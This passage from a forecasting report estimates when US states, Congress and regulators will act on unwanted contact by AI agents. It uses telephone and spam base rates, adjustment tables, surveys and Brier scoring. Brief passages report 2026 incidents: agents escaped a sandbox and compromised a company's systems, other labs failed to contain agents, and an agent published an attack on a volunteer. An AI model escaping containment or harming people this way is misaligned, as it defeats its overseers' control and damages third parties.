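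The best evidence for the second adjustment is the EU's speed on AI, which *Accountability in AI* put at about twice its speed on data protection. The dates alone suggest an even bigger difference. The EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995, 15 years after the OECD published principles on the subject, and proposed its AI law in 2021, two years after the OECD's AI principles. But the first interval ends with a law and the second only with a proposal, and the OECD may have been late on data protection and early on AI. Doubling is a fair estimate for Europe. It is less well supported for the United States, though there is some American evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill on chatbots and young users, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

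The forecast gives a rule a modestly higher chance because AI agents are spreading quickly. In the older cases, most of the delay came before regulators began writing, and fast adoption could shorten that stage. Agents reached millions of users within weeks of their launch, so regulators cannot dismiss them as rare, as the FCC did with recorded calls in 1980, and they will see any harm sooner. The increase is small partly because it overlaps with the doubling for attention. Agents also change faster than telephone networks did, which people usually expect to slow regulation. A definition that fits the agents of 2027 may miss those of 2029, and a legislator who knows this may prefer to wait.

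Serious incidents in 2026 also bear on the forecast. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also disclosed failures to contain agents. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, helped hold an event on the policy response, where a member of the House cybersecurity subcommittee gave the keynote. Events in Washington, on their own, are weak evidence that regulation is near, since the 1977 petition and bills on recorded calls came 15 years before the national rule.

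Existing laws let regulators respond quickly, as the FCC did with cloned voices, but a quick response makes a new rule less urgent. The second question requires a rule that names AI agents, so existing laws make that outcome less likely.

White House opposition is the strongest reason to doubt that federal action will come before 2029. On the day Newsom signed the California bills, the heads of leading AI companies were in Washington endorsing President Trump's plan for the industry to regulate itself. Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the new Congress could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). But a majority is not enough to override a veto, and the president's appointees run most of the agencies that write regulations.

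The reduction is only a half because presidents sometimes sign laws that their officials dislike, as President Bush did in 1991. AI companies facing a different law in every state might also come to want a federal one, as email marketers did in 2003 when California banned spam. Their lobbying would then raise the chance of a federal rule and probably weaken it.

### A lasting fall in unwanted contact by agents

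Three of the older abuses came under effective enforcement in a combined 111 years of waiting, including the two open cases, which is a rate of 0.027 a year. The third question also leaves one year less before each deadline, because the second of its two years must be over by then. To count for the end of 2029, a fall must show up by 2028.

| Step | Change to yearly rate | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
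|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 0.027 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| No older abuse came under control within ten years | × 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Developers can identify users and cut them off | × 2 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Many senders will be hidden or abroad | × 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Forecast | | 1% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Range | | 0–1% | 1–5% | 3–10% | 6–22% |

The forecast for 2027 is 1 percent rather than zero because someone may read the terms differently from the person who wrote them. The low end of the range leaves out the increase, and the high end leaves out the last reduction.

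The argument for faster control is that most people rent their agents from a few large companies. These companies know which account an agent runs on, usually have payment details, and can close the account immediately. In the spam case, control came from this kind of bottleneck, the servers that ran the botnets. After the July breach, it was clear whose agents were responsible because OpenAI had been running them itself.

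A swindler would choose a model that anyone can download, because it can run on rented computers in any country without a developer monitoring it. The people who run these models can move as easily as robocallers did. Developers may promise that every agent will soon carry a verifiable identity, but such promises have usually taken longer to fulfill than expected.

These two arguments are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, so the forecast adjusts for neither. The high end of the range is more likely if almost all abusive agents run on the big companies' servers, and the low end if abusers use downloaded models.

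Nobody publishes a count of unwanted contacts by AI agents, and an email from an agent looks like any other email. Without a count, the question depends on penalties, which the FCC has mostly failed to collect. Agents could cause much less trouble by 2036 and the answer would still be no, because nobody could show it. The low figures are therefore estimates of the chance that somebody can demonstrate a fall in harm, which is smaller than the chance that harm falls.

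### Are phone and email abuse the right comparison?

The base rates fit the third question best. An agent that calls strangers to sell insurance does the same thing as a recorded-message machine and breaks the same laws, and the same two agencies will deal with it. The base rates fit less well when an agent breaks into a company's computers or publishes an attack on a volunteer, as happened in 2026. Hacking has been a crime for decades, so the open question for break-ins is who is responsible for what the agent does.

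The politics also differ, because legislators who worry about powerful AI escaping human control might regulate agents as part of a general AI law. Hardly anyone had that fear about fax machines. The doubled rate in the forecast is meant to account for this, but a different set of cases might do so better.

Data protection is a natural alternative. Like AI, it involves a general-purpose technology, affects nearly every industry, and has been the subject of an international debate about principles. Europe's data protection rules came into force in 1998, 18 years after the OECD's data protection principles. The AI Act's first bans applied in February 2025, less than six years after the OECD's AI principles, so on this measure Europe has become about three times as fast.

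Europe now starts drafting laws sooner, but it does not write them much faster. Work on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's stricter successor to the directive, began in 2012, and the regulation became enforceable six years later. The AI Act's strictest duties are due in December 2027, more than six years after the Act was proposed.

For the United States the same comparison gives the opposite result. The American government endorsed the OECD's principles in 1980 and passed no law to match them. States were still filling the gap in 2026, when Orrick's list of new laws included privacy acts in Alabama and Oklahoma. Data protection is therefore an open case with a lag to a general national rule of at least 46 years. Adding it to the five communications cases gives five rules in 130 years. Taken through the same adjustments, the federal forecast falls:

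| Cases used | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five communications abuses | 3% | 13% | 23% | 71% |
| The same five plus data protection | 2% | 8% | 16% | 52% |

The lower row stays inside the range already given, so the choice of cases matters less than the adjustments, at least for the next five years. Replacing the telephone cases altogether with data protection would be a mistake. The United States has many narrower privacy laws, including ones for health records and children, and counting them would give a much shorter lag. A narrow rule would also satisfy the second question, as long as it names agents. The main forecast therefore keeps the five original cases, but the alternative is a reason to lean toward the lower half of the range for 2036.

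### What experts and forecasters expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European academics, officials, think-tank staff and people from industry in two rounds in mid-2024. Four-fifths of those who answered thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Few expected governments to severely restrict ever larger models in the next few years. The panel rated adequate money and staff for enforcers as most important for keeping the EU's rules useful, ahead of the law's wording and how it sorts AI uses by risk.

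That supports a low forecast for the third question and, more weakly, the gap between it and the first two. It gives no basis for correcting any of the figures, because the experts rated statements on a five-point scale and did not estimate the probability of a specific rule by a specific date. The panel was also small and European, with only one or two people from industry in each round, and it met before ordinary customers could buy an agent. One member objected to the idea that regulation trails technology, arguing that laws set the values new technology then has to meet.

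American officials look more willing to regulate AI than the federal stalemate suggests. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which 64 percent of local policymakers agreed that government should regulate AI and 16 percent disagreed. Local policymakers do not write state laws, and people who favor regulation in general can still vote down a particular bill. But this level of support makes sustained resistance in all fifty states unlikely, and the first question requires only one state to regulate.

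Live forecasting questions allow a closer comparison, although all of them cover AI in general. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events, has a question on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The combined forecast was 35 percent in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). By November it had dropped to 25 percent, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025).

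This report's forecast gives a federal rule on agents about a 6 percent chance by the end of 2028, a quarter of the 25 percent Metaculus gave in November. Most of the gap exists because the Metaculus question is broader. An executive order would count, and so would a requirement to test models that didn't mention agents. If one in three qualifying measures were a statute or regulation that named agents, the 25 percent would fall to about 8. The one-in-three is a guess, but the two forecasts are consistent unless it is far off. The Metaculus figure also predates the midterm elections and the incidents of 2026, both of which should have raised it.

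A question covering a shorter period suggests that executive orders are the main source of the difference. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers only 2026, stood at 21 percent in July with 820 forecasters. That is high for the second half of one year, compared with 25 percent for more than three years. The reasons listed on the page included a watered-down executive order. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the probability of the same outcome was 26 percent in May. Under Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a single new safety requirement on any private AI developer, such as mandatory incident reports, would be enough.

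Forecasters were far more pessimistic when only a statute counted. Metaculus forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a federal AI bill passing before 2026 from 5 percent in August 2025 to 1 percent in November. The RAND forecasters also finished at 1 percent, and no such law passed.

### Events that should change the forecast

A forecast made in December 2026 should not survive major news unchanged. These events would matter most:

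- Congress blocks state AI laws for three years without imposing duties of its own. If the block began in mid-2027, the state forecast for 2029 would fall from 68 to about 10 percent, and the one for 2031 from 87 to about 55.
- Congress blocks state laws but puts federal duties on agents in their place. The second question would then resolve as yes when those duties took effect, and the first would probably stay at no for years.
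- Either chamber passes a bill that names agents and places duties on the people behind them. Bills on recorded calls, spam and spoofing each passed one chamber first, and Congress enacted a version of each within about three years. Those cases are all successes, so a rise in the 2029 federal forecast from 13 to about 40 percent is enough.
- An agent harms a large number of identifiable people early in 2027. Doubling the federal rate for that year and the next would raise the 2029 forecast to 18 percent. A White House change of heart in favor of binding rules would have the same effect.
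- A court decides that a person who gives an agent a telephone account and a goal is the legal caller. Enforcement would become easier and a new federal rule less pressing, so the third forecast should go up and the second down, each by a little.
- A regulator or a telephone company starts to publish a count of contacts by agents. The third question could then resolve on evidence of harm, without waiting for penalties. Independent audits may help here. California has just joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state framework for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale, though nothing obliges auditors to count unwanted emails.

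Hearings, executive orders, voluntary standards and statements that regulation is coming should barely change the forecast, because they were common in the older cases and did little to predict when regulators would act. One more state bill should barely change it either, since nine in ten fail.

### How to score it

The usual measure for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, subtract the outcome from the probability, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and square the result. The score is the average of those squares over all *N* questions:

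$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question *i* and $o_i$ is its outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Answering 50 percent to every question gives 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and lets forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

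The RAND forecasters gave a federal AI law a 1 percent chance of passing. It didn't pass, so their Brier score was (0.01 − 0)², or 0.0001. If it had passed, their score would have been 0.9801. Some sites add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles both scores, so scores from different sites may not be comparable.

The three forecasts for the end of 2027 are 20, 3 and 1 percent. If none of the three events has happened by then, the score is (0.04 + 0.0009 + 0.0001)/3, or about 0.014. If a state law is in force but the other two events have not happened, the score is (0.64 + 0.0009 + 0.0001)/3, or about 0.21.

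These scores mean little alone, because almost everyone scores well on rare events. They are more useful when compared with the starting figures, before any adjustment. For the end of 2027, those figures are 31 and 6 percent for the first two questions and the same 1 percent for the third.

| Outcome at the end of 2027 | Adjusted forecast | Starting figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | 0.014 | 0.033 |
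| Only a state law is in force | 0.214 | 0.160 |

If the starting figures keep scoring better than the adjusted ones, the adjustments made the forecasts worse, and the next forecaster should leave them out. Results from one date are not enough to show this. Three questions at four dates make twelve forecasts, but these are far from independent. A state law that takes effect in 2028 and stays in force, for example, decides the answers for 2029, 2031 and 2036. The twelve forecasts are worth perhaps four or five separate tests. A better test would apply the same method to other harms that regulators are only beginning to notice, and score those forecasts together with these.
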